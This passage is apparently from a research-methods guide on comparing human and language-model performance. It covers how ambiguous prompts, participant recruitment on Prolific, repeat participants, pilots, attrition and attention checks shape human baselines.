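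Even this study gave people some guidance. Before starting, workers read that every page contained a yes-no question, that each correct answer earned an extra 10 cents, and that a high score would qualify them for a study paying $15 an hour. These instructions gave them good reason to look for a question behind a remark about zoning, and the obvious candidate was the second sentence, which was in quotation marks and followed by a question mark. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received a similar hint about a yes-no question, but T0++ and Flan-T5 did not. Webson and colleagues also acknowledge that inference may be an unusually natural task to fall back on.

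Workers' past experience can also help them interpret a task, and changing the survey page can't remove that help. In a pilot run, 29 people who said they had never taken part in language research on MTurk seemed to follow explicit instructions more closely than an unscreened group of 67. Webson and colleagues considered the result inconclusive and did not exclude experienced workers from the main study.

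Another pilot shows why they asked only one test question. Undergraduates answered 32 questions in a row with the same instruction. Some judged whether sentences were grammatical and got no feedback. Every sentence was grammatical, so these students kept answering "Yes" and began to doubt the instruction. One decided that "grammar" might also cover whether the statement was valid. Feedback also changed how people read the instruction. One student had an instruction about paraphrasing but got feedback that followed the answers for inference, and soon switched to inference. The pilot was tiny, with eight students in the version with feedback, but it shows people using earlier questions to work out what the researcher wanted.

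### Riddles with and without a trick

People and models can fall back on different readings when a question's form is misleading. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles and altered each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday.

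Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for people, so reporting only the average would have hidden the difference.

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, models had looked for a trick. Memorization seems to be part of the cause. Given the first 40% of each real riddle, some models could reproduce much of the rest, and the best one completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

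The experiment's 100 participants were adults from Princeton University's participant pool, not crowdworkers. They wrote their answers on paper in a quiet room on campus, with no time limit. Each person got three real and three altered riddles in random order, while the models answered every riddle separately. So only the people could notice that some riddles had no trick, which could have made them less inclined to look for one in the next. Using only each person's first riddle would remove this difference but discard five-sixths of the human data.

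Fascendini and colleagues also dropped eight human answers because the participant already knew the riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles they had memorized. They ran every model with extended reasoning switched off, while people could think for as long as they liked. These differences make the gaps between people and models hard to interpret, but they can't explain why models did worse on altered riddles than on real ones, because the models answered both under the same conditions.

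### Giving models practice

The opposite approach is to give models the help that people normally get. Psychologists measure working memory with the n-back test, in which letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. Gong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did badly when n was 2 or 3 and concluded that it had a memory limit of about three items, similar to people's. Hu and Lewis (2024) suspected in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* that models with low scores had misunderstood the task.

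They asked each model to name the letter it was comparing with the current one, so that a wrong answer would show which task the model was doing. If the letters are K, A, K, a model doing 2-back compares the last K with the first. A model that compares it with A is doing 1-back. Before each test sequence of 24 letters, the models saw another complete sequence with the correct answers.

All the models were perfect at 1-back. At 2-back, Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time, Gemma 2 27B 57% and Qwen 1.5 14B 9%. Qwen did 1-back throughout, while Gemma began with the right task but drifted toward 1-back as its mistakes accumulated. Gemma gave 1-back answers a higher probability than 2-back answers without the worked sequence, and a lower probability with it. The low scores therefore came at least partly from failing to understand the task or stick to it, and a good demonstration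 could help.

Hu and Lewis then gave the models practice closer to what researchers give human participants. Each model worked through four-letter sequences, got feedback on each, and moved on to the test after two correct answers in a row. Qwen failed to do this in ten attempts. Gemma's 2-back score rose from 57% to 61%, but its 3-back score fell from 36% to 31%. Llama's 3-back score fell from 93% to 62%. However, Llama's 10-back score rose from 57% to 72% when its prompt instead contained a full worked sequence for every level from 1-back upward.

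Practice modelled on a human study can thus hurt a model that does well with another kind of practice. Some help also changes the test. Scores rose sharply when the models wrote out the most recent letters before each answer, which people taking an n-back test wouldn't have time to do. Hu and Lewis reported those scores only for comparison.

Models can also get more help than people. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) used a game in which a helper sees a character move across a grid of keys and locked doors, reads the character's request and works out which gem the character wants. The requests were clear in eight scenes, incomplete in six and ambiguous in six. In one scene, the character heads for a blue key and asks for "the red key," but there are two red keys, one of them behind a blue door. The helper should bring the one within reach, so that the character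 can open both a blue door and a red door on the way to the gem. Only 56% of participants identified the goal.

The 52 participants were students with STEM backgrounds. Each did ten scenes, which took about 10 to 15 minutes each. The models did all 20 scenes with two prompts. One gave them nearly the same information that the participants got, including two worked scenes. The other had seven worked examples and some additional rules.

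| | Goal identified, nearly the same information | Goal identified, seven examples and extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5% | 30% |
| People | 80% | Not tested |

The middle column may be somewhat unfair to the models. People watched animations of the grid, while the models read it as rows of text. Only the models had to decide whether each request was clear, and they often labelled clear requests unclear. Saad and colleagues believe this lowered the models' other scores. A limit of 512 tokens per answer may have held back DeepSeek-R1 in particular, since it writes out long chains of reasoning.

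In the last column, the models had an advantage because they got extra rules and examples that the participants didn't. The rules stated that a request might be unclear and that the models should infer the gem from the character's movements, which is much of what the test was supposed to measure. Saad and colleagues also tried different numbers of examples and settled on seven because adding more didn't help. The result shows that GPT-4o can match these students with this help, but not that it interprets an unclear request as well as they do without it. The lead is also small, given that each of the 20 scenes is worth five percentage points.

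### Less help for people or more for models

Withholding help from people makes sense when the aim is to learn how they read a prompt the first time they see it. But asking each person only one test question requires a new participant for every answer, and Webson and colleagues concede that the setup is artificial, because people usually get some chance to become familiar with a task, even in experiments. A bare prompt can also be a poor test of a model. A model trained only to continue text might follow a question with a joke or a blank line, which is one reason Webson and colleagues chose models with further training on instructions.

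More practice makes sense when the question is whether a reader can do the task at all. Webson and colleagues expect worked examples to be more productive for studying this in future, although they would not ignore results from prompts without them. But when a prompt is ambiguous, examples can remove the ambiguity that the researcher wants to study.

A compromise is to have people and models first practice the format on a different task with a clear answer. Before the hiker prompt, for example, they could be told to label a few sentences by whether each mentions food. This would teach them what the arrow and the letters are for without hinting directly at animals or outdoor places. It might still bias them toward rules about what a sentence mentions, so the practice task needs to be as different as possible from both readings.

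Researchers can also measure the effect of the help directly by testing people and models with and without it. This requires a second group of people, and some of those without help may quit, but the models need only another run. Tamkin and colleagues could have added their three orienting statements to the models' prompts to see whether the scores changed.

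## Recruiting participants and keeping each person to one study

Recruitment settings determine which people a human baseline describes. Prolific offers several hundred filters for selecting participants. It verifies their age and country of residence, and takes a few other facts, such as approval rate, from its own records. Most of the other filters rely on self-reports.

Four studies from 2026 made very different recruitment choices. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Carlos Hartmann's study of "they", compared people with and without a declared background in language study. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues) asked people and models short comprehension questions in 12 languages. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues) looked for tasks on which people could make up for an AI system's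 mistakes. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues) tested whether people check a chatbot's recommendation less carefully after it has asked them about their preferences.

| Study | Who could take part through Prolific | People | Questions each | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* | Women aged 20–27 with English as a first language | 66 | 48 | £15 an hour |
| Moskvina and colleagues | Native speakers of 12 languages, 40 for each | 480 | 126 | In line with Prolific's guidelines |
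| Xu, Dahmani and colleagues | "Fact Checkers" from a pre-qualified pool, with fluent English, an approval rate of at least 80% and a desktop or laptop | 424 | About 18 | £15 an hour |
| Zheng and colleagues | People with English as a first language, an approval rate above 99% and at least 200 past studies | 188 | 3 | £3, plus a £0.20 bonus |

### What the filters do to the sample

Country and first language affect how people interpret ambiguous requests. Most Americans read "sales on 3/4" as March 4, while most British people read it as April 3. If a sample mixes the two groups evenly, a model that follows either convention will match only about half of the participants.

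Filtering by country doesn't ensure that participants are fluent in English. Prolific warns that fluency "isn't guaranteed by default" and advises researchers to add a filter for it. Every filter except age and country also hides the study from people who left the corresponding question blank. Participants can't see which filters a study uses, so they have little reason to misreport their first language to get into a particular study.

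The choice of language can change the measured gap between people and a model. In the multilingual study by Moskvina and colleagues, a typical question gave the sentence "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. People's estimated accuracy was between 94% and 98% in every language. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reached 94% in Spanish, 82% in English and 59% in Japanese. If the study had included only English speakers, it would have found a gap of 12 percentage points, but the gap was 39 points in Japanese and almost zero in Spanish.

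Filters for expertise are less dependable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, the 41 crowdworkers who had told Prolific they had skills in "English language" classified 68.5% of the comments correctly, compared with 69.0% for the 25 who had not. Seven local students, whom Hartmann chose for their results in linguistics classes, scored 80.8%, even though nearly all spoke English as a second language. With so few students, their lead over the crowdworkers was not statistically significant. Hartmann suspects the filter didn't help because the label "English language" didn't make clear that it meant linguistics, not because linguistics skills are no use for the task.

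Hartmann wanted to require a linguistics degree, but the filters for sex, age and first language had already left too few people. Researchers can spot such a shortage while setting up a study, because Prolific shows a live count of matching participants. Prolific's rule of thumb is that 40–50% of them will respond, so a study of 720 people needs about 1,440 to 1,800 matching participants.

Researchers can also repeat a screening question at the start of the survey. If someone's answer no longer matches the filter, the survey can send them to a separate exit page, and Prolific then asks them to return their submission.

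A device filter matters most for long or carefully laid-out material. Reading a long document on a phone adds an auxiliary demand. A narrow screen can also break the lines of a prompt in new places, so that people see a different layout from the one the model receives. However, the filter excludes people who only use a phone. A survey may need country filters for practical reasons too. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues left out Italy and Germany because several links in their tasks didn't work there.

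### Specialist pools

The fact checkers in that study came from a group that Prolific calls AI taskers. Prolific picks candidates from its top performers and tests their logic, attention to detail and ability to follow instructions, according to its *Access the top 1% of AI taskers, on demand*. The candidates then complete real evaluation tasks, such as ranking model outputs and spotting factual errors.

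Using a test to select participants made sense for a study in which people had to check facts, read long documents and detect deception. But Xu, Dahmani and colleagues describe their result as a frontier model, GPT-5-mini, beating "naïve humans" by about 19 percentage points. The model was compared with the majority answer of several people who had passed the test. A random group from Prolific might have done worse.

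AI taskers are a poor substitute for ordinary readers when a prompt is ambiguous. Prolific selects them partly for following instructions, which is one of the behaviors Webson and colleagues set out to measure with misleading prompts. AI taskers have also seen many prompts written for models and may have learned what prompt writers tend to want. Ordinary participants have some of this experience too. Half of the 180 people whose data Zheng and colleagues analyzed used generative AI every day. AI taskers could still be useful as a second group, since a difference between the two groups would suggest that experience or selection affects how people read the prompt.

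### Experience and approval rates

Researchers often use a high approval rate to find careful participants, but their thresholds vary a lot. A participant with 200 reviewed submissions could have up to 40 rejections if the minimum is 80%, but only one if the rate must be above 99%.

People with a long record of approved work have also had a lot of practice as participants. Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015), in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, had people complete the same 12 experimental tasks twice, a few days, a week or a month apart. The differences between experimental conditions were markedly smaller the second time, especially for people who had switched to a different condition.

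With AmbiBench, for example, a participant could get the informative instruction in one study and learn that X marks a proper noun. If the same person got a similar prompt a week later with the category withheld, they might look for proper nouns straight away. Hiding the category would then seem to make less difference than it does for a new reader.

In 2016, Prolific cited this research when it added a filter for the number of studies a participant has done. *New prescreening filter* (Damer, 2016) gives the example of recruiting only people who have done fewer than ten. That limit would suit a study of first impressions, but it makes the approval rate almost useless, because one rejection in five submissions already brings a newcomer down to 80%. Requiring at least 200 studies makes the approval rate more informative but excludes newcomers. If the aim is to learn how people outside research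 would read a prompt, less experienced participants are probably the better choice, even if the researcher has to discard more careless answers. The number of past studies is also only a rough measure of experience with the task, since someone could complete 200 shopping surveys without ever labelling a sentence.

### How pay can change a reading

Prolific sets a minimum pay rate, but researchers can choose between flat pay and a bonus that depends on the answer. A bonus for each correct answer can encourage effort on a test with clear instructions. If the prompt is ambiguous, participants can also infer from the bonus that the researcher has a correct answer in mind.

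If participants are paid a flat rate, someone who thinks X and Y are equally reasonable answers to the hiker prompt can type whichever letter comes to mind first. A ten-cent bonus for a correct answer gives them a reason to search for a hidden rule and wonder what the researcher was thinking, even though the bonus can't help them find the rule and either letter earns five cents on average. Webson and colleagues' ten-cent bonus may have encouraged the same kind of search.

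A bonus for matching the most common answer would reward people for predicting how others read the prompt, and someone might give up their own reading because they expect it to be unusual.

Zheng and colleagues rewarded effort without giving such a hint. Two of the three recommendations each participant saw broke one of the user's stated requirements, and a bonus for finding mistakes would have revealed this. Instead, the researchers promised £0.20 for "careful answers" and never mentioned errors. They paid the bonus to everyone who finished all three scenarios and passed the attention checks. At the median time of 17 minutes, total pay was about £11.30 an hour.

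Generous pay doesn't guarantee usable data. Hartmann calls £15 an hour very high for Prolific but still excluded 23 of the 41 self-declared experts. Excluding them raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. The local students cost $68.75 per 100 answers, and *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* concludes that they were cheaper.

That comparison is unfair to the crowdworkers. Hartmann pooled them with the students, removed people who scored below chance on the comments that needed extra context, and kept the more accurate half of the rest. This rule would discard half of any group, however careful its members were. It also removed five of the seven students, but the price given for students doesn't include this loss. With the same adjustment, 100 usable answers from students would have cost about $241.

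### Keeping out people who have seen the test

De-duplication ensures that no person counts twice within a study or across related studies. Tamkin and colleagues did this by filtering Prolific IDs. The procedure has three steps, and the researcher must prepare the first before anyone answers.

The survey must record each participant's ID. When someone opens the study, Prolific adds codes identifying the person, the submission and the study to the survey link. Researchers have to set up the survey software to save these codes with the answers. They can ask participants to type their ID instead, but some will mistype it or enter a false one. If the survey saves no ID, Prolific generally can't supply it later. Some researchers can also use signed links, which expire after two minutes and let the survey software detect an altered ID.

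The next step is to block people who took part in earlier studies, including pilot runs. Prolific's *How can I prevent specific participants from accessing my study?* describes two tools for this. One filter excludes everyone from chosen earlier studies, including people who returned their submission or ran out of time, since they may already have read the prompt. The filter covers only studies in the same workspace, the shared account area where a team keeps its projects. To exclude anyone else, researchers can paste a list of participant IDs into a custom blocklist.

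The filter blocks only people who finished the earlier study before the new one went live. If a researcher launches two versions of the hiker prompt as separate studies at the same time, nobody has finished either, so the same person can do both. It is safer to put both versions in one study and have the survey software assign them at random. Prolific can then limit each person to one submission, as in the sample study in *The prolific.api package*, a guide to running Prolific from the programming language R.

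After collecting the data, researchers compare participant IDs across all the data files, including those from pilots. If an ID appears twice, the natural rule is to keep the earlier answer, since the person had already seen the task when they gave the later one. Researchers should settle this rule before they look at the answers, so that they can't keep whichever answer suits them.

A rough calculation shows how many repeats to expect without any blocking. If two studies draw n₁ and n₂ people at random from the same N eligible participants, the expected number who do both is:

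n₁ × n₂ / N

Keeping each person to one study matters much more when filters narrow the eligible pool. If two studies each recruit 720 people and all of Prolific's roughly 245,000 active participants are eligible, about two people would do both. If filters cut the pool to 5,000, about 104 would, or 14% of the second sample. The true overlap would probably be higher, because some people take part in far more studies than others.

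IDs identify accounts rather than people. Prolific's *Methodological justification pack* acknowledges that some people open second accounts to take part more than once. To prevent this, Prolific checks internet addresses, emails and phone numbers, and uses face scans to confirm who owns an account. Sharing or selling an account puts two people behind one ID. Prolific repeats the face scan from time to time but never during a study, so a researcher can't be certain who typed a particular answer.

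Checking Prolific IDs can't identify people who saw the test on another platform. Someone who answered Webson and colleagues' questions on MTurk could join Prolific today with an ID that appears in no earlier study. Participation in similar studies by other teams is just as hard to detect, unless the teams share their lists of IDs. Researchers can at least ask participants whether the task looked familiar. They should ask this after participants have completed the task, so that the question doesn't prompt them to search their memory for a solution.

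Chandler and colleagues also recommend new materials and larger samples, according to APS's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*. New sentences are easy to produce from AmbiBench's templates and would keep returning participants from reusing remembered answers. Those participants could still remember that the trick is to choose between two features.

### One prompt or many for each person

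Giving each person only one prompt rules out practice effects but is expensive. At $12.50 an hour, a six-minute study costs $1.25 per person. In AmbiBench, each model answered 720 prompts for each of two kinds of instruction. Matching one set would take 720 people and $900 before platform fees, and matching both would take 1,440 people and $1,800.

Most of that money pays for time participants spend on things other than answering. Suppose the prompt takes 20 seconds and the consent form, introduction and final page take the remaining 5 minutes and 40 seconds. Someone who answered 20 prompts would need 12 minutes and 20 seconds and earn about $2.57. Collecting 720 answers would then require only 36 people and cost about $93, roughly a tenth of the price.

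Collecting many answers from each person is cheaper, but answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, so 720 answers from 36 people contain less information about how people in general read the prompt than 720 from different people. Later answers also depend on earlier ones. A participant who decides that X means "animal" in one prompt is likely to notice animals in the next.

Some studies need many answers from each person. Moskvina and colleagues wanted to know how consistent people and models were, so they asked every question three times. With 42 questions, including two attention checks, this made 126 trials, which they presented in random order. Learning was less of a concern because the task was always the same and the instructions were clear. But they say fatigue and lapses of attention may explain why two of the three models were more consistent than people.

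As a compromise, researchers can give each person a few ambiguous prompts that involve different features, in random order, and then compare first answers with later ones. If they agree, the later answers are probably safe to use. If they differ, the first answers still form a valid, though smaller, one-prompt study.

### The same precautions for models

Starting a new conversation for each prompt is the equivalent, for a model, of recruiting a new person. Otherwise, earlier prompts and answers become part of the input and can act as extra examples. Researchers also have to switch off features that carry notes between conversations. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, the models got one Reddit comment at a time, while people scrolled through 48 on a single page, so only people could compare comments.

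Moskvina and colleagues ran each model 40 times to match the 40 speakers of each language, and treated the runs as "pseudo-participants". Runs of one model on the same prompt vary mainly because the software picks tokens at random, whereas people also differ in their schooling, their dialect and what they last read. The 40 runs therefore measure how much one model's answers vary. Another 40 runs would make that measurement more precise, but would not be equivalent to adding participants.

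Starting a new conversation doesn't remove what a model learned in training. A model that trained on the test is like a participant who has already done the study, and an exclusion list can't fix that. The models that could recite riddles almost word for word had this advantage. AmbiBench's prompts are public, so newer models may have trained on them. New sentences from the same templates would prevent recall, but a model could still have learned how such puzzles work, as davinci did from 272 prompts. It is safer to write a new test after the model's training has ended and keep it private until both the people and the model have answered.

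## Pilot runs, attention checks and participants who quit

A pilot run is a small trial that researchers use to find faults before they collect the main data. For an ambiguous prompt, it should show whether people understand the page, how long they take and where they quit. It should also test whether a proposed fix clears up confusion about the page without removing the ambiguity under study.

### Pilots of an ambiguous task

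Suppose several people in a pilot of the hiker prompt write that they didn't know what to do. The researcher could add either of these sentences:

- "Type one letter, X or Y, after the last arrow."
- "Look at where each sentence takes place."

The first sentence explains the page without changing how plausible either rule is, while the second reveals the outdoor rule. Many real fixes, such as AmbiBench's advice to continue the pattern, fall between the two.

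Researchers can test a fix by adding a second prompt with a clear task, such as labelling sentences by whether they mention food, and showing the new sentence to only half of the pilot participants. If the new sentence only explains the page, more people should get the clear prompt right, while the split on the hiker prompt should stay the same. But a small pilot will detect only a large shift. If 12 of 20 people go by location without the new sentence and 16 of 20 do with it, the difference could easily be chance.

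Small pilots are better at finding faults. If a fault affects a share p of people, the probability that at least one of n participants runs into it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In a pilot with 20 participants, the chance that at least one person runs into a fault is 88% if the fault affects one person in ten and 64% if it affects one in twenty. The pilot gives only a rough idea of how common the fault is. If 6 of 20 people quit, the true quit rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 52%.

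Open questions after the prompt help explain participants' answers. In their student pilot, Webson and colleagues asked participants how they had chosen between "Yes" and "No" and what they thought of the instructions. One student, whose instruction was about grammar, replied that the real question seemed to be whether the statement was true given the paragraph, which yes-no answers alone would not have shown so clearly.

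The survey should also save each page as the participant submits it, so the researcher can see where people stopped. Someone who leaves at the prompt may be reacting to it, unlike someone who leaves at the consent form. The median is a safer time estimate than the average, because one person who leaves the page open over lunch can raise the average a lot.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) studied how the wait for a chatbot's reply affects users in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. They first ran three pilots, with 20, 30 and 30 people, to check whether participants could tolerate delays of 2, 9 and 20 seconds and tell them apart. Participants could, and the researchers changed only some wording and layout. The researchers barred pilot participants from the main study and left the pilot data out of the analysis. Both precautions suit studies that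 use ambiguous prompts, especially if the wording changes after a pilot.

A pilot can also change what a study measures. Zheng and colleagues tried two kinds of planted mistake on 21 people. Six noticed a recommendation that broke a stated requirement, but only one noticed a factual error. The researchers dropped the factual errors because they couldn't measure what makes people less likely to catch a mistake that almost everyone already misses.

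A prompt that everyone in a pilot reads the same way may be of little use for studying disagreement. But if researchers keep only the prompts that divide people, their results no longer describe vague prompts in general. They also need new participants to measure how much people disagree, because some prompts will have divided the pilot group by chance.

### How quitting changes the result

Attrition is the loss of participants who start a study and quit before the end. It biases the result when the people who leave would have answered differently from those who stay. Suppose 100 people start a labelling test. Seventy understand it and score 90%, while 30 are confused and would score 50%. If the confused people all leave, the study reports a human score of 90%. The full group would have scored:

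0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 50% = 78%

A model that scored 85% would appear to do worse than people, although it would have beaten the full group by seven percentage points. In general, the reported score is too high by:

q × (S − L)

Here q is the share who quit, S is the average score of those who stay, and L is the average score those who quit would have got. In the example, the error is 0.30 × 40, or 12 points. Researchers can't observe L, but it must be between 0% and 100%, so the full group's score must be between 63% and 93%. If they assume that those who quit would have done at least as well as guessing, the range narrows to 78–93%.

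Quitting can also exaggerate agreement when a prompt has no right answer. Suppose 60 of 100 people notice only the location in the hiker prompt and answer X. The other 40 notice both rules, see the ambiguity, and would split evenly between X and Y. If everyone finished, the study would record 80 X's and 20 Y's. If 30 of those 40 quit in annoyance and the remaining ten split evenly, it would record 65 X's and 5 Y's, raising the share of X from 80% to 93%.

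Zhou and Fishbach (2016) ran standard psychology experiments online in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, and 30% to 50% of participants quit. They also showed how uneven quitting can produce false results. Collins, in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, reports that in one experiment, people who imagined applying eyeliner weighed about 23 pounds less than people who thought about aftershave. Many participants had left after seeing the writing task, and women made up 43% of those who remained in the eyeliner group but 30% in the aftershave group.

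The share of women probably explains only part of the gap. If the men weighed 30 pounds more than the women on average, a difference of 13 percentage points in the share of women would account for about four pounds. Chance or other differences between the people who stayed would have to explain the rest.

Another false result was that recalling a few happy events takes more effort than recalling many, presumably because people who struggled to think of many events had quit.

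A third experiment that Collins describes gave a more believable result. In it, 198 people stated their position on gun control, half were asked to explain it in writing, and everyone was then asked to state it again. Explaining seemed to increase support for gun control. But 36% of the people asked to explain quit, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody in the other group did. Without the dropout figures, readers would have had little reason to doubt the finding.

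A study that compares a clear instruction with a vague one is open to the same error, because people are more likely to quit when the instruction is vague. Researchers also can't assume that careless participants will be the ones who quit. In *Data Replicada #6*, Joe and Leif (2020) repeated an experiment in which some people wrote about three things they had done last week and others wrote about three times when resources were scarce. Everyone then judged the quality of ten computer monitors from their prices. As in the original study, the scarcity group relied less on price.

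However, many more people had quit the scarcity group. Joe read the written answers and classed 23.4% of them as bad in the scarcity group, compared with 11.1% in the other group. Some bad answers, for example, were just the word "good". The difference is probably because honest people who couldn't think of three examples quit, while people willing to type anything stayed. Participants who had followed the instructions showed no sign of the original effect. The original researchers replied that the share of bad answers had not differed between the groups in their own data.

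Zhou and Fishbach roughly halved attrition by telling people how important it was not to quit midway and asking them to write out "I will answer open-ended questions." A study using ambiguous prompts could similarly warn people that a question may seem unclear, but this would encourage them to look for a second meaning.

In a follow-up with 2,101 people, Joe and Leif had half of them do the tedious part, counting vowels, and confirm that they wanted to continue before being assigned a writing task. Far fewer people quit later, but many more still quit the scarcity task than the other one. The researchers gave up on the question and called the results inconclusive.

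Since no remedy is reliable, researchers should at least report how many people started and finished each version. On Prolific, participants who stop partway normally return their submissions, so a researcher who counts only approved submissions will miss these people. Prolific's *How do I reject or return a submission?* also lists an unfinished study as a valid reason to request a return.

### Checks and how they go wrong

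Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* describes the two kinds of attention check that Prolific allows. One tells the participant which answer to choose, such as "click 'Strongly disagree' for this question". The other contains a statement that nobody could sensibly agree with, such as that the participant swims across the Atlantic to get to work every day. A participant must fail at least two checks before the researcher can reject the work, or one if the study is shorter than five minutes.

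This rule protects careful people but lets some careless ones through. Suppose a study has two checks with five options each and rejects only people who fail both. Someone who clicks at random has a (4/5)², or 64%, chance of failing both, and so a 36% chance of avoiding rejection. Someone who reads carefully but slips on 5% of checks has a 0.25% chance of being rejected.

Attentive people often fail attention checks because of how the checks look. Prolific's *Failed attention checks* explains that people may skip text that seems unnecessary, especially when a check resembles the questions around it. In *Checking the Checkers* (2024), Gordon, who works for Prolific, and Cozzolino report that the type of check researchers use most is very poor at telling attentive people from inattentive ones.

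Kay (2025) tested data quality with pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should tend to disagree with the other. On MTurk, over 96% of the pairs showed the opposite pattern, as they would if many people agreed with everything. Neither common attention checks nor recruiting workers with good reputations solved the problem. On Prolific, most pairs showed the expected pattern.

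Kay concludes that researchers can't trust MTurk data at all, which would cast doubt on many older human baselines. But this conclusion is hard to apply to every result. For example, random clicking would not explain why participants in the study by Webson and colleagues scored zero on inference with one misleading prompt.

A comprehension check tests whether people understood the instructions. Prolific requires researchers to put it at the start, let people reread the instructions and give them at least two attempts. With the hiker prompt, a researcher could safely ask whether the answer should be a letter or a full sentence. Asking what X stands for would make participants choose a reading before they answered, and marking one answer wrong would reveal which reading the researcher preferred.

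Time limits are a crude test of effort. Webson and colleagues set their limit one standard deviation, a measure of spread, below the average time for all five questions:

126.6 − 93.6 = 33.0 seconds

The times formed two clear clusters, one of very fast workers and one of everyone else, which supports setting a minimum time between them. The formula is unreliable because a few very slow people increase the standard deviation, which can lower the limit. Any minimum can also exclude fast readers who see only one meaning, while a maximum time removes people who stop to weigh two readings.

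Rules about response patterns exclude people who, for example, give the same answer every time. In the student pilot by Webson and colleagues, every sentence was grammatical, so such a rule would have removed anyone who followed the grammar instruction perfectly.

### When a reasonable reading looks careless

Researchers can't use an unexpected answer to an ambiguous prompt as evidence that a participant wasn't paying attention. Someone who replies "both" to the hiker prompt has broken the format, but may have read the prompt more closely than anyone who typed X.

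Even researchers who specialize in data quality can misjudge what a careful person would say. Joe and Leif asked people to compare four shapes and rate statements such as "Object a) is dissimilar to both c) and d)." They first wrote that no human being should agree with these statements. A reader who agreed with two of them emailed Joe and Leif, who corrected the article the day after publishing it. A careful person could reasonably consider a black square and a black circle dissimilar even though they share a color.

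Excluding people who disagree with the majority would be no safer. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, asked people whether each of 30 indirect messages to a chatbot sought information, sought guidance or expressed a feeling. In the final sample of 51, everyone agreed about at least one message, but for another the most popular label got only 43% of the votes. Removing everyone who chose a different label for that message would have discarded most of the sample and made a divided result look unanimous.

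Control questions can have the same effect if they resemble the test. In the main analysis by Webson and colleagues, only 238 of the 504 people got both controls with misleading instructions right. These people also followed the misleading instruction in the test question much more strictly than the whole group did. A mistake on these controls could come from carelessness, but it could equally come from judging the inference instead of doing the instructed task.

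Attention checks are safest when they are unrelated to the ambiguous question. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues mixed unrelated simple factual questions and instructions in with their tasks. In a study with only one ambiguous prompt, the checks should come after it. Prolific cites evidence that attention checks can change how people behave, and a participant who has just seen a trick question may look for a trick in the next one.

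Researchers should set exclusion rules, like the rule for repeat participants, before they see any answers, ideally in a preregistration (a dated public plan). The plan should state the checks, the number of failures allowed, any time limit and how to treat answers such as "both".

### How many people studies exclude

The shares below are not directly comparable, because some are shares of everyone recruited and others are shares of only the people who finished. The studies by Zheng and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues tested people who were using AI, so they aren't human baselines, but their participants were given similar checks.

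| Study | Starting count | Excluded | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webson and colleagues | 597 responses | 93 (15.6%) | Under about 33 seconds for five questions |
| Hota and Jokinen, experiment 1 | 60 recruited | 9 (15.0%) | Failed checks or incomplete answers |
| Hota and Jokinen, experiment 2 | 90 recruited | 6 (6.7%) | Failed checks, or incomplete or invalid answers |
| Hota and Jokinen, experiment 3 | 30 recruited | 1 (3.3%) | Failed quality criteria |
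| Zheng and colleagues | 188 finished | 8 (4.3%) | Failed attention checks |
| Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, people without AI suggestions | 424 in the data | 4 (0.9%) | Failed attention checks |
| Tan and colleagues | 343 finished | 103 (30.0%) | Mostly technical problems |

The study with the highest exclusion rate had few careless participants. Tan and colleagues excluded 34 people because of missing records, 63 because the chatbot's replies took too long, and three because they withdrew consent. Only one person failed an attention check and two answered too fast, together about 1% of the 309 people with usable records. The overall exclusion rate alone would have made the participants seem much more careless than they were.

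How participants were selected before the study explains some of the other differences. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used a pool of people who had already passed Prolific's tests, and Zheng and colleagues required an approval rate above 99%. But a high approval rate doesn't guarantee careful work. Webson and colleagues required a rate above 98% on MTurk and still excluded almost one response in six. Webson and colleagues' time limit also removed people an attention check might have missed.

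The exclusion rules are sometimes unclear. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues excluded people who "failed to pass 1 out of 3 attention checks", which could mean missing any one check or, much more leniently, missing all three. In two other parts of their study, where people had help from AI, the same procedure excluded none of 46 participants in one and 3 of 62 in the other.

Researchers should report results with and without exclusions, as Webson and colleagues did, so that readers can see how much the human baseline depends on the exclusion rule.

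### Rejecting work on Prolific

Researchers can exclude someone's answers from the analysis without rejecting the work. A rejection denies the person payment and counts against them, and Prolific removes participants who get too many. Webson and colleagues paid all the workers whose answers they excluded.

Prolific's *Who should I reject?* allows rejection when a participant:

- skips a crucial question that the survey required them to answer
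- fails enough attention checks
- makes clearly too little effort, for example by typing gibberish instead of a paragraph
- finishes exceptionally fast
- fails an authenticity check, which flags answers that may not be the person's own work

Researchers can't reject a submission because the participant was slow, had technical problems or scored below a threshold. They can leave low scorers out of the analysis but must still pay them. Participants who fail a comprehension check twice should return their submission rather than be rejected. The list of valid reasons for rejection doesn't include an unexpected reading of an ambiguous prompt.

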